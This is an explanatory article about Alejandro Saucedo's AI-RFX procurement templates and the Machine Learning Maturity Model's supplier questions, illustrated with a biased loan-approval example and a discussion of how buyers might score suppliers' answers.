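# Alejandro Saucedo's AI procurement framework and machine learning maturity model

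## What are the AI-RFX framework and the maturity model, and why did Saucedo promote them?

AI-RFX is a set of free document templates for organisations that want to buy machine learning systems, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, a research group founded by the software engineer Alejandro Saucedo, released the set in November 2018. Its core is the Machine Learning Maturity Model, which consists of 63 questions about a supplier. Each question is paired with a "red flag", a warning sign that is usually the absence of some process or capability.

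The documents address the gap between what a supplier knows about its AI system and what a buyer can find out. A supplier can present a good demonstration and a high accuracy figure, but the buyer usually cannot inspect the model. The buyer therefore has little way of knowing whether the system will do as well on their own data, or whether the supplier would notice if it got worse. AI-RFX moves the buyer's attention from the model to the organisation behind it. A procurement manager who cannot judge a neural network can still ask whether the supplier keeps old versions of its models and can restore one when an update goes wrong.

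### The vocabulary of buying

Procurement is how an organisation chooses a supplier and agrees a contract. Early on, the buyer may issue a request for information (RFI), a loose document asking what the market can provide. In a request for proposal (RFP), the buyer states its needs and asks suppliers to bid. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a government agency that issues an RFP takes responses until a closing date and may then sign a contract with the winning bidder. This kind of formal competition is called a tender, though people also use the word for the bid itself. An agency that wants a particular supplier can skip the competition with a "sole-source" request. "RFX" is trade shorthand for RFIs, RFPs and similar documents, with the X standing for whatever the buyer is requesting.

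None of this is unique to AI, but AI makes it harder. According to the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, a public body buying an emerging technology can struggle to find the best route to market, engage with innovative suppliers and write suitable AI-specific criteria. AI-RFX mainly addresses the last of these difficulties.

In most fields, a maturity model is a series of levels against which an organisation assesses itself. The Open Data Institute's *Data Ethics Maturity Model*, for example, has five levels. At the lowest, good processes are missing or improvised; at the next, the organisation has begun to refine and repeat them. Version 1.0 of the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning's *Machine Learning Maturity Model* has no levels or scores, and the Institute itself described it as "checklist-style". By "maturity" the Institute meant both technical quality and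 responsible development, including attention to expert knowledge and to everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. The organisation, since renamed the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety, now presents the model as a four-level framework.

### The Institute and the 2018 release

Accounts differ slightly on when the Institute was founded and by whom. NumFOCUS's *Case Study*, an interview with Saucedo by a non-profit that supports open-source scientific software, gives the date as January 2018. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's *About the Institute* gives 2017 and names two founders, Saucedo and Lucy Yu, a technology executive and former policymaker. EuroPython's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2018), a conference biography, names only Saucedo as founder. The earliest dated record is a public code repository that the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning (2018)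 opened on 2 March 2018 for its website and principles.

Saucedo had a full-time engineering job at the time. According to EuroPython, he was Head of Deployed Engineering at Eigen Technologies and led several teams of machine learning and DevOps engineers in London and New York. (DevOps combines writing software with keeping it running.) He also ran a consultancy, Exponential, in the same two fields. NumFOCUS adds that before joining the Institute he led a machine learning department that automated regulatory compliance, and worked with lawyers to turn their expertise into models. That experience is at least consistent with the maturity model, since many of its questions concern whether the supplier involves experts in the buyer's field.

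AI-RFX came out later the same year. The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning's *AI-RFX Procurement Framework* (2018) is a repository dated 14 November 2018 that holds only a short readme file and a licence. The original set consisted of the maturity model and two templates the Institute built from it, an "AI Request for Proposal Template" and an "AI Tender Competition Template". The Institute put the maturity model on the open web, but readers of the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning's *The AI-RFX Procurement Framework* had to request the full framework through a contact form. The present range differs slightly, as the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's *The AI-RFX Procurement Framework* describes templates for RFPs and RFIs.

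None of these documents lists an individual author. The Institute credited AI-RFX to "a group of domain experts" and put a committee in charge of outside contributions. Saucedo's documented role is founder and public advocate.

The Institute calls its terms an MIT licence, after a short, permissive licence common in open-source software. Anyone may copy, change or sell the framework if they credit the Institute and include a link and an overview of the licence. The framework comes "as is", without warranty, so the Institute does not guarantee that a buyer who relies on it will choose a good supplier.

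The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning states in the maturity model that its questions cover only the machine learning part of a purchase, and that the buyer still has to assess features, services and anything specific to the industry in the ordinary way. The questions suit only tasks too complex for rule-based software. Buyers with small projects may leave sections out, and buyers who already have approved criteria can use the document as a reference.

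### The eight principles underneath

The maturity model grew out of *The Responsible Machine Learning Principles*, an earlier set of commitments that the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning offered to technologists who design, develop or maintain systems that learn from data. Sharing4Good's *The 8 machine learning principles*, a repost of the Institute's page, preserves the original names and wording. Each principle corresponds to one heading in the maturity model, which the Institute calls a criterion.

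| Principle | Commitment, in brief | Criterion in the maturity model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human augmentation | Assess the impact of wrong predictions and, when reasonable, design in human review | Operational process design |
| 2. Bias evaluation | Keep developing ways to understand, document and monitor bias | Data and model assessment processes |
| 3. Explainability by justification | Keep improving transparency and explainability where reasonable | Explainability by justification |
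| 4. Reproducible operations | Build the infrastructure for a reasonable level of reproducibility | Infrastructure for reproducible operations |
| 5. Displacement strategy | Document what an organisation needs to know to soften the impact of automation on workers | Change management capabilities |
| 6. Practical accuracy | Fit measures of accuracy and cost to the field of use | Practical benchmarks |
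| 7. Trust by privacy | Protect data through processes that stakeholders know about | Privacy enforcing infrastructure |
| 8. Data risk awareness | Take data and model security into account during development | Security risk processes |

Every principle originally began with the words "I commit to", so each was an individual engineer's promise, which nobody else could easily enforce. The maturity model turns the principles into criteria for questioning suppliers, who may lose a contract if their answers are poor. For example, the fourth principle is a promise to build infrastructure for reproducibility, and the matching criterion has a buyer ask whether a company can version its models, retrain old ones and reproduce an error that turned up in live use.

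The checklist carried over a weakness from the principles, their reliance on the word "reasonable". The word qualifies four of the eight commitments, and "where reasonable" recurs throughout the red flags. A document meant for every industry probably can't avoid some such qualifier, but it leaves buyers to decide how much is enough. That is the hardest judgement, and some buyers may be using the checklist because they can't make it themselves. The Institute has since reworded the principles and added a ninth.

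### Saucedo's case for procurement

Saucedo told NumFOCUS that in early 2018 there was a lot of high-level conversation about AI ethics, but "what nobody could really understand is what is the infrastructure required" to keep a system from doing harm, or which processes had to be in place. He argued that people with sound moral commitments could still end up in an immoral position because they did not know how to put them into practice. A team that opposes discrimination may still train a model that rejects every woman who applies for a loan, as in an example he uses in talks, because nobody broke the results down by sex.

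He drew the same distinction on a slide at the EuroPython conference two years later. *Meditations on First Deployment* (Saucedo, 2020) sorted practitioners on a grid with two axes. "Ethical" meant roughly that a person ought to do good, and "empowered" that the person knows how to. Further appeals to conscience do nothing for people who are ethical but unempowered, because they lack tools and procedures. People who are unethical but empowered need a different remedy. Saucedo told NumFOCUS that the Institute's mission was to "empower people that have the right intentions and restrict the ones that don't", which covers both groups. A procurement questionnaire can do a little of each, by showing willing suppliers what to build and giving buyers grounds for turning unwilling ones away.

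In the maturity model, the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning gave a more technical reason for the focus on infrastructure. Companies had begun to use machine learning to automate critical processes at scale, which meant turning models into products. This work spanned data science, software engineering and DevOps, and in industry it also involved domain experts and policymakers. It lacked shared standards, and the Institute offered AI-RFX as a first step towards them.

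In the NumFOCUS interview, Saucedo explained why the questions should go to suppliers, and not just to engineers, by comparing them to a security questionnaire. Many companies already send one to software suppliers before signing a contract, to ask about matters such as encryption and access to data. With the maturity model, buyers can also ask whether a supplier can report statistics beyond simple accuracy, version its models and monitor them in use. Saucedo said the aim is to make sure that suppliers "actually have what their Powerpoint says they have", although he did not expect any of them to meet every point.

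The analogy to security questionnaires is a good one because buyers already know how to handle them, but the two share a weakness. Both rely on the supplier's own statements, and a supplier that exaggerates on its slides can also exaggerate on a form. It can easily answer yes to "Do you have a process for this?" The Powerpoint test therefore works only if the buyer also asks for a demonstration or a document. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's later *Machine Learning Maturity Model* puts more emphasis on such evidence and lists the minimum that suppliers should provide for each area.

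The second part of Saucedo's argument concerns blame. He told the EuroPython audience that large ethical challenges "cannot fall on the shoulders of a single software developer", and he set out responsibilities for the individual practitioner, the delivery team and the organisation. In practice, he told NumFOCUS, domain experts would join data scientists in analysing the data, evaluating the model and monitoring it in use. Accountability would then be in the right place, and a junior data scientist would not unfairly take the blame for an accident. Procurement fits this argument well because a lone developer, even one with good habits, cannot answer questions about staffing, documentation, handover and release cycles on a company's behalf. The company has to have arranged those things itself.

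In the keynote, Saucedo divided the work of responsible AI into three layers: high-level principles, industry standards and regulatory frameworks, and open-source software that implements good practice. He did not explicitly assign AI-RFX to a layer, but it fits most naturally in the second, which he defined as practical guidelines that set the standard for risk assessment and evaluation. His slides followed the same order, going from the eight principles to the procurement templates and then to a list of open-source libraries. The maturity model's slide included the line "From principles to a checklist".

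The Institute's own projects developed in that order. NumFOCUS reports that the principles led to AI-RFX, which in turn led to XAI, a free software toolbox for finding imbalances in data and examining how a model behaves. A supplier that failed the questions about bias could start fixing the problem with a tool from the same organisation that wrote the questions. Saucedo thought the bottom layer was indispensable, and one of his slides described principles as useless without a foundation for putting them into practice.

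Saucedo later worked at Seldon, a start-up that built tools for putting machine learning into production. He was Engineering Director there by March 2020, when Lorica (2020) interviewed him for a podcast, *The responsible development, deployment and operation of machine learning systems*. According to the biography for a 2021 keynote, *Meditations on First Deployment* (Saucedo and Alavi Bajstan, 2021), his teams at Seldon worked on deployment and monitoring products. This is relevant to his advice because a supplier could satisfy parts of the maturity model's longest criterion, 13 questions on the infrastructure for running models, by buying such products. But the questions do not call for any particular vendor's product, and a supplier can also meet them with free or in-house software. Saucedo is now Director of AI, Data & Platform at the online retailer Zalando.

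The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning's slide deck *Meditations on first deployment* (2018) presented the procurement framework. It became public on 29 November 2018, two weeks after the AI-RFX repository. Saucedo reused the title at EuroPython in 2020 and for the 2021 keynote at a LatinX in AI event during the NeurIPS machine learning conference, while broadening the subject to responsible development in general.

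Saucedo's articles from his years at Seldon put more weight on law. In a piece summarised in Justicia's *Ensuring artificial intelligence is humane and regulated* (2020), he argued that good regulation that compels organisations to adopt best practice can spur innovation, because confidence and stability encourage investment. His VentureBeat article, *4 principles for responsible AI*, covers human augmentation, bias, explainability and reproducibility. It does not mention procurement, but he explains in it why a buyer might care about reproducibility. To get the same result twice, a team has to keep the model's code, learned weights, runtime environment and inputs constant, because a change in any of them can alter the output.

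Procurement remains part of the Institute's programme. In an undated post about its relaunch as the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety, it promised further updates to the procurement templates. Its home page now sets out a four-phase strategy that moves from principles for individuals to processes for organisations, then standards for industries and finally regulation for nations. The Institute also argues there for procurement as governance more directly than Saucedo did in 2018: "Governance becomes measurable when organisations assess capability and request supplier evidence."

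## What does the maturity model ask a supplier?

Version 1.0 of the maturity model covers each of its eight criteria with an explanation of why the subject matters, a list of what suppliers must be able to show, and questions with their red flags. The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning expected suppliers to answer "explicitly or implicitly" in their proposals, so a buyer can send the questions out as a form or refer to them while reading a bid.

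| Criterion | Questions | What the buyer wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practical benchmarks | 9 | Does the supplier measure accuracy, speed and computing needs in ways that suit the task? |
| 2. Explainability by justification | 7 | Can anyone give adequate reasons for a decision? |
| 3. Data and model assessment processes | 5 | Does the supplier look for undesired bias, before and after launch? |
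| 4. Infrastructure for reproducible operations | 13 | Can the supplier version, restore, debug and scale its models? |
| 5. Privacy enforcing infrastructure | 8 | Can insiders misuse or expose personal data? |
| 6. Operational process design | 6 | Where do people need to check the outputs? |
| 7. Change management capabilities | 7 | Who handles rollout, training and the effect on staff? |
| 8. Security risk processes | 8 | Can outsiders get at the data or the models? |

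Every criterion ends with a question about the expertise of the supplier's staff, and six of the eight also have one about documentation. Together these make up 14 of the 63 questions. They are probably the easiest for a non-technical buyer to check, since the buyer can ask to see CVs and manuals.

The criteria also build on each other. Explainability depends on benchmarks, because a supplier needs sound measures of accuracy before it can justify a model's decisions. In the PDF edition, the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning made the assessment of bias depend on both. The design of human review depends on the assessment of bias, and change management depends on the design of human review. A buyer who skips the benchmark questions therefore weakens the answers to four other criteria.

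### Benchmarks and explanations

Question 1.1 is whether the supplier can report measures other than accuracy (the share of predictions that a model gets right), such as precision and recall. For a model that approves loans, precision is the share of approved applicants who deserved approval, and recall is the share of deserving applicants the model approved. Reporting only accuracy is a red flag, and so is the lack of a confusion matrix (a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer) or similar insight. Question 1.2 is whether these measures fit the buyer's purpose, and question 1.3 is whether the supplier decides what counts as a correct prediction the way a domain expert would. The rest of the criterion covers matters such as processing time, hardware and the cost of training a new model.

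The Institute bases its explainability requirement on how people explain themselves. A doctor or lawyer defends a conclusion by giving reasons, not by pointing to the neurons that fired. Likewise, suppliers do not have to account for every weight (a number the model learns in training). They do have to make a reasonable case that the system, alone or together with a person, can justify a decision at least as well as a domain expert would.

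The requirements add that suppliers must measure how well decisions are justified at present, in numbers, to provide a baseline. That is a sensible demand, but none of the seven questions follows it up and the Institute gives no method for measuring the quality of a justification. The questions are more modest:

- **2.1, audit trails.** Can the supplier show which data went through the model? The red flag is the lack of a record that a person can read.
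- **2.3, reasons for results.** Can the supplier explain how the inputs led to an outcome? This red flag applies only where a justification is required, for instance because nobody reviews the output or the use is critical.
- **2.4, complex models.** Does the supplier use explanation techniques such as SHAP and LIME when it builds deep learning models?

SHAP calculates how much each input raised or lowered one prediction relative to the model's average output. LIME makes small changes to one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for similar cases. A buyer can use either method to find out that an applicant's postcode counted against her. Someone who knows lending has to judge whether the postcode *should* have counted, which is presumably why question 2.5 covers whether the supplier works with domain experts to build their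 knowledge into the model.

### Bias

The Institute treats bias as unavoidable because any decision with more than one option favours something. A lender, for example, is deliberately biased towards people who repay their debts. The aim is to match the "desired bias" to the buyer's objectives and to find and reduce undesired bias.

Question 3.1 is whether the supplier checks that its training data is representative. Question 3.2, on undesired bias during development, has three red flags: the supplier does not analyse which inputs matter most, does not break accuracy down by input (by age group, say), or does not look for unwanted correlations between inputs. Question 3.3 covers the live system. A supplier should have alerts for when performance drops below a threshold, and it should know why it tracks its chosen metrics. Asking about that choice is useful when a supplier's demonstration is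 mostly dashboards.

### Reproducible operations

The longest criterion deals with a problem that is worse in machine learning than in ordinary software, because retraining can change a model even if the code stays the same.

Suppose a customer complains in June about a decision the system made in March. The supplier first has to know which model was live in March (question 4.1, on versioning), because the later steps are hard without that. If it no longer has that model, it has to train it again (4.2). Before it can look for the cause, it has to run the original input, taken from the audit trail (2.1), through the model and get the same output (4.6). If a recent update caused the problem, question 4.5 is whether the supplier can put the previous model back. The red flag is that it cannot do so without "an unreasonable level of disruption".

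Retraining an old model usually means keeping the old data, which can conflict with a duty to delete personal records. The maturity model has no question about this conflict, so a buyer with sensitive data should add one.

Other questions concern separate environments for development, testing and live use, the ability to handle larger loads, and regular updates. Under 4.13, outsourcing a large part of the supplier's core software without a sensible reason is also a red flag.

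### Privacy and security

The Institute divides data protection by the source of the threat. Privacy covers deliberate or accidental violations by "internal" parties, and security covers "external" threats.

On privacy, question 5.1 is whether only people with explicit permission can see user data. Question 5.2 concerns anonymisation, and one red flag is a method too weak for how confidential the data is. Suppliers must also guard against re-identification, in which someone uses other information to work out whom an anonymous record describes. Question 5.5 is more specific to machine learning and covers personal information inside a trained model. A model can retain details of the records it was trained on, so a supplier that secures its database may still leak those details through the model.

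The security questions are more conventional. Buyers ask whether the supplier encrypts model data in transit and in storage (8.2 and 8.3), and whether it reuses keys and passwords across deployments (8.4), since a leak at one customer could then give an attacker access to another customer's system. Only question 8.5 mentions an attack specific to machine learning, the adversarial attack, in which someone slightly alters an input to make the model err. The Institute intended these questions to supplement the usual security questionnaire.

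The division between insiders and outsiders is less clear in practice, because an outsider with a stolen password looks like an insider. Access control appears under both headings, in 5.1, 8.1 and 8.7.

### The people around the system

Operational process design is mostly about keeping a human in the loop, where a person reviews some or all outputs before they take effect. The Institute wants suppliers to have a process for deciding whether review is necessary, based on the harm a wrong prediction could do (6.1). Separate questions cover temporary review of a newly launched model (6.3) and scheduled checks afterwards, for example weekly or monthly (6.4).

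Under change management, a supplier should have plans for rollout, training and handover. Question 7.5 covers "stakeholders that are automated", the Institute's term for people whose work the system takes over. The red flag is having no plan for the impact of automation or for the time it frees up, and there is no mention of redundancies.

### A loan model put through the questions

Saucedo's usual teaching example shows the kind of problem a buyer can find by asking these questions. A company wants to automate loan approvals that an expert has handled manually. In his EuroPython slides, the team has 8,000 rows of data with known outcomes. The model reaches 99% accuracy and the team considers it ready for production, but Saucedo calls it "a disaster" on the next slide.

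He explained the fault to NumFOCUS. The data contains twice as many men as women, and the approval rate for women is significantly lower. The model learns to reject every woman because that gives the highest accuracy.

If the figures from the slides and the interview describe the same data, about 2,670 of the 8,000 applicants are women, and a model with 99% accuracy makes about 80 mistakes. It can therefore reject every woman as long as no more than 80 of them, or 3%, had received a loan in the past.

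This also makes question 1.1, on metrics beyond accuracy, less helpful than one might expect. Suppose that half of the men had received loans and the model classified every man correctly. Precision would be perfect and recall would be about 97%, because the 80 rejected women are few compared with the roughly 2,670 approved men. Recall among women would be zero, but a supplier would know this only if it calculated recall for women separately.

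Question 3.2 exposes the fault, since a breakdown of results by sex would show it immediately. The search for correlations matters too, because deleting the "sex" column would not remove all the information about sex. Saucedo mentions that names correlate with gender, and the example data has a "relationship" column that includes the value "Wife".

The red flag for the breakdown is one of 15, out of the document's 76, that apply only "where reasonable". A supplier could reply that a breakdown was not reasonable because it never recorded applicants' sex. The buyer would need to decide beforehand whether to accept that answer.

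The other relevant questions would each have given a partial warning:

- **1.2, fit with the objective.** Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, while a lender loses different amounts from a bad loan and from a good customer turned away. Saucedo has the team compare the two costs and then choose precision or recall as its main measure.
- **3.1, representative data.** A comparison between the training data and the people likely to apply would have revealed the imbalance before launch.
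- **3.3, monitoring.** This would catch the fault only after launch, and only with the right metric. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so accuracy on approved loans could stay high while the model turned every woman away. Approval rates by sex would show the problem.
- **6.1, human review.** A supplier that had thought about the harm of a wrongful rejection would have had a reason to keep a person involved.

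In Saucedo's remedy, the team can first rebalance the data by upsampling (adding or repeating examples from the smaller group) or downsampling (removing some from the larger one). The model then decides only the applications where its confidence is at least 80%, and a person handles the rest.

The 80% threshold is weaker protection than it sounds, because a model can make biased decisions with high confidence. In *explainability and bias*, the code for a 2019 version of the talk, a model rejects a 52-year-old woman with 86% confidence, so under the threshold no human would have seen her application. An explanation tool accounts for the rejection with a rule: when an applicant is separated and female, the model gives the same answer about 97% of the time.

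Suppliers can run many of these checks with *XAI*, a toolbox from The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning that grew out of AI-RFX. It can rebalance a dataset, compare a model's results by sex or ethnicity, and show what manual review would achieve at a given threshold. The Institute still labels it alpha software. Its only listed function for production monitoring requires the correct answers as an input, which a lender does not have for rejected loans.

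This is a classroom demonstration, and it gives no evidence that the questionnaire prevents such failures. It also doesn't measure the effect of rebalancing the data. The slide after the rebalancing reads "Much better..." without a figure, and the published code still trains the model on the original split, right after a comment about a "newly balanced dataset".

The loan applicants in the published code appear to be people from a US census dataset, with "loan approved" as a new label for a high income. The columns match those of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), an extract from the 1994 census that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The opening rows also match *uci adult income*, a copy of the same data.

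### Unfairness that stays the same

The Institute writes in the maturity model that bias "boils down to the error between development and production". It explains that models degrade in use because new data differs from the old, prices rise with inflation, and people and projects change.

The Institute's definition of bias reasonably describes what engineers call drift, and it fits a model that does well in testing but fails after launch. But it misses unfairness that is the same in both. If a lender has always turned down qualified women and still does, a model trained on its records will reproduce that pattern in both development and production. The definition would not count this as bias because there is no error between the two.

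Saucedo himself used a broader definition a few months later. The abstract for his 2019 talk, *A practical guide towards algorithmic bias and explainability in machine learning*, divided undesired bias into "a-priori societal bias" and "a-posteriori statistical bias". The IEEE (2022), a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards, defined algorithmic bias by its effect, as predictions that "disproportionately favor" one stakeholder over another. It agreed with the Institute that nobody can avoid bias completely.

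The questions are better than the definition, but none deals directly with label bias, one of the three data problems that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes. Question 3.1 covers underrepresentation, which means too few examples of a group. The search for correlations in 3.2 should find proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, as names do for gender. Label bias means that the recorded "right answers" are themselves skewed. The closest question is 1.3, under which the supplier's idea of a correct prediction should match a domain expert's. A supplier with skewed labels could still pass if that expert is the loan officer who made the unfair decisions.

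The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning has reworded the criterion since changing its name. Suppliers must now address unwanted bias in data and model behaviour and, as a separate problem, account for changes between development and production.

### The IEEE standard on bias

The Institute did not plan to rely on its own five questions indefinitely. In 2018 it was helping an IEEE working group draft P7003, a standard on algorithmic bias. It expected suppliers to be able to obtain a P7003 certificate confirming that they had suitable processes.

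The standard took just over six more years. IEEE (2025) approved it as IEEE 7003-2024 on 11 December 2024, published it on 24 January 2025 and offers the text for free. The whole effort lasted seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research group where the working group's former chair had been a fellow.

The standard centres on a "bias profile", a record of the decisions a company makes about bias throughout a system's life. *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the main steps. The company identifies who influences the system and whom it affects, checks that the data represents them, and watches for changes in the incoming data and in how inputs relate to outputs. The IEEE working group wants to optimise "productive" bias and mitigate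 harmful bias, a distinction much like the Institute's between desired and undesired bias.

IEEE's description of the 7003 standard does not mention a certificate. IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, in which authorised experts assess the ethics of a product, but the programme's 2022 criteria for bias carry a notice that they are not an IEEE standard. A buyer can reasonably ask for a bias profile or a CertifAIEd mark today, but the mark does not prove that the supplier follows 7003.

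### Errors in version 1.0

The original questions need editing before anyone sends them out, because their numbering is inconsistent. The introductory table puts reproducible operations third and data and model assessment fourth, but the body reverses them. The body's order is safer to cite, because later criteria refer to data and model assessment as number 3. The final two questions on change management are numbered 5.7 and 5.8, the same numbers as two privacy questions, so an answer to "5.7" could be about either topic.

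Some red flags do not match their questions. Question 3.4 is about documenting the assessment of data and models, but its red flag is a copy of the one about explainability in 2.6. Question 8.1 is about access for privileged users, but its red flag is about identifying security risks. The red flag for 8.6 is worded backwards. Taken literally, it applies to a supplier that has no process for exposing confidential information in its logs. Question 4.8 is about scaling "vertically", which normally means using a more powerful machine, but its red flag describes splitting work across several machines.

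The PDF has two requirements on bias that the web version lacks, and one of them swaps the numbers of the benchmark and explainability criteria.

None of these errors is serious, and a careful reader could fix them all in an afternoon. They do suggest that the document had little outside correction, although the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning released it as open source so that the community would improve it. The Institute's AI-RFX repository was last changed nine minutes after it was created in 2018, and it had no forks (copies that others make in order to modify a project) as of August 2025, according to an index of open-source software. The Institute's newer list of minimum evidence is no substitute for a corrected questionnaire, because its single line on reproducible operations is much less specific than the 13 questions. That line covers versioning, rollback, diagnosis,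 redeployment and separate workflows for development and live use, which is enough to start a conversation with a supplier.

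## How does a buyer turn the answers into a decision, and is there evidence that this works?

The Institute now recommends a flow of five steps, from a buyer's first requirements to the running of the contract. The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning gives each step only a title and a one-word tag such as "score" or "control", so buyers have to work out the details themselves. In practice the steps might go like this:

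1. Define governance requirements. The buyer decides which of the 63 questions matter for its project and writes them into the RFP. A lender would keep the questions on bias, while a factory that wants to spot cracked parts could drop most of those on personal data.
2. Set evaluation criteria. The buyer decides how much each answer counts and which failings rule a supplier out.
3. Request supplier evidence. Suppliers answer the questions and back up their answers with documents or demonstrations.
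4. Compare and document responses. The buyer scores the bids and writes down its reasons.
5. Carry obligations into delivery. Promises in the winning bid become terms of the contract. A supplier that says it can restore an earlier model, for example, agrees to do so within a set number of hours.

For the last two steps, the Open Contracting Partnership's *14 evaluation tips* similarly recommend keeping detailed records of criteria, scores and decisions, and putting rollback and incident procedures into the contract.

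Buyers need to set the scoring rules before reading the bids, because a buyer who sets them afterwards can make almost any bidder win. A buyer who doesn't know what is normal in the market can first send suppliers a few of the questions in a request for information (RFI) to find out whether any of them can meet a requirement before making it compulsory.

### Eight red flags for a small project

Buyers with small projects can leave out parts of the maturity model, but the Institute does not say which questions to keep. The closest thing to a short list is a slide from Saucedo's 2020 EuroPython keynote, where he picked out eight red flags. He gave no tests for them, so the tests in the table are examples of what a buyer could ask for.

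| Red flag: the supplier has no way to... | Closest questions | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| keep versions of its models | 4.1 | Identify the model that was live on a date the buyer picks |
| decide whether an expert must check a new model's low-confidence results | 6.2, 6.3 | Show the written rule and some cases that went to an expert |
| develop across separate test and live environments | 4.4 | Trace a recent update from one to the other |
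| put an earlier model back without undue disruption | 4.5 | Do it in front of the buyer |
| limit personal data to people with explicit permission | 5.1 | Try to open a record from an account without permission |
| judge the need for human review by the harm of wrong predictions | 6.1 | Show the assessment from an earlier project |
| encrypt machine learning data in transit and in storage | 8.2, 8.3 | Provide an outside auditor's report |
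| use specialised measures of performance where the task needs them | 1.1, 1.2 | Calculate them on a sample of the buyer's data |

Three of the eight questions come from the criterion on reproducible operations, and none come from the criteria on bias, explainability or change management. This is odd, because in the same talk Saucedo marked bias and explainability as the core issues in his loan example. A buyer who relied on these eight questions could approve the supplier of that loan model, since none of them requires a breakdown of results by sex. Anyone buying a system that makes decisions about people should add question 3.2.

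### Missing scores and levels

The Institute for Ethical AI's *AI-RFX Procurement Framework v1.0* has no weights, pass mark or maturity levels, so a buyer who has collected all the answers does not know whether one red flag should end a bid or ten are tolerable.

The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning refers to four levels on the home page of its current website, and writes on the model's page that each procurement criterion "asks where the organisation sits on the model's capability levels", but neither page lists the levels. A buyer can't grade a supplier using the four phases of the Institute's own strategy, which appear on both pages, because no company can advance to the level of national regulation. The Institute used to send out the full templates on request, so those copies may include a scoring sheet. It also promises levels in its *Agentic Maturity Model*, which is still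 a draft.

Published levels would help because most of the 63 questions are about whether the supplier has some process, so the natural answer is yes or no. A supplier that restored an old model once, after a customer complained, and one that rehearses the procedure every month could both truthfully answer yes to question 4.5. Ferreira, Grilo and Maia (2025), in *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, used a four-step scale that would distinguish them. An "unaware" organisation has not considered the issue, a "reactive" one responds to outside pressure, a "proactive" one builds the practice into its business processes, and a "strategic" one makes it part of its overall strategy.

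### Two invented suppliers

Without agreed weights, the same answers can produce different winners. Alder and Birch are invented suppliers that sell prediction software to lenders and factories. The table shows how many questions each supplier answers without raising a red flag.

| Criterion | Questions | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical benchmarks | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Explainability | 7 | 4 | 6 |
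| Data and model assessment | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reproducible operations | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Privacy | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Operational process design | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Change management | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 63 | 46 | 44 |

Alder wins by 46 points to 44 if every question is worth one point, but Birch wins with an average of 75% to Alder's 66% if the eight criteria are weighted equally.

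Counting red flags favours the topics with the most questions. The Institute wrote 13 questions on reproducible operations and five on bias, so reproducible operations gets 21% of the marks and bias only 8%. A lender would probably want something closer to the reverse. A factory might reasonably give 40% of the marks to reproducible operations, 20% each to benchmarks and security, and split the rest equally among the other topics. Alder would then win by 87% to 58%.

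A pass mark can change the result again. If a supplier must pass at least half the questions under every criterion, both bids fail. Alder's bid falls short on bias, human review and change management, and Birch's on reproducible operations.

Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* warns organisations against a single overall score because it can mask critical gaps. Alder scores 73% overall even though it does almost nothing about bias. A sensible compromise is to choose a handful of questions on which a red flag disqualifies the supplier, and use weights only for the rest.

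### Can a buyer trust the answers?

All of these calculations depend on the suppliers' own answers being true. Saucedo did not expect any supplier to meet every point, so he said in the NumFOCUS interview that buyers can assess what suppliers can do now "together with the commitment for some of these to be in their roadmap".

Accepting a roadmap for closing a gap is useful because a supplier that can admit the gap without losing the contract has less reason to hide it. This depends on the buyer accepting some gaps, and a roadmap is easy to write. The commitment is enforceable only if the contract includes a delivery date and a consequence for missing it, such as a withheld payment. Accepting roadmaps also doesn't address the problem of a supplier that claims to have no gaps.

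Suppliers can get around a requirement without lying. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) had a Harvard lab look for ways to follow the wording of *AI Procurement in a Box*, a World Economic Forum toolkit for governments, while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly. A supplier could say that its model for scoring cancer severity was too complex to explain, even though a simple model might have been just as accurate. A supplier could also show that its model was equally accurate for black and white defendants, even though the model's mistakes rated black defendants as too dangerous and white defendants as too safe. An official without training in machine learning might accept either answer.

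Zick and colleagues found few blind spots in the checklists. They concluded that a checklist reminds experts what to check but does not replace expertise, just as a pilot's checklist does not enable a passenger to fly the plane. This is a problem for AI-RFX, which the Institute wrote partly for procurement managers who are not experts. Such a manager can confirm that a breakdown by sex exists, but may need help judging whether it is the right one.

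Honest people also disagree about their own organisation. When Ferreira and colleagues piloted their maturity model in Portugal, several people at each organisation filled in the same form. Senior staff tended to be more optimistic. One company's legal director strongly disagreed with statements that colleagues mostly accepted, because legal directors count a practice only if it is written down and someone controls it. A new employee skipped 35 of the 57 statements. These respondents were not trying to win a contract and did not know how their answers would translate into a maturity level, whereas any supplier can look up AI-RFX and read the red flag beside each question.

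Buyers can make up for some of this by asking for proof. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) includes notes on what to check and record for its questions, and advises buyers to look for a practical explanation instead of a "trust us" response. For the maturity model, the most convincing proof is usually a demonstration on material the supplier did not choose. The buyer can hold back some of its own past cases, have the supplier run them, and calculate the results for each group itself. It can also pick an old decision from the audit trail for the supplier to reproduce, or ask an existing customer what happened the last time an update went wrong.

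### Putting the questions to one's own systems

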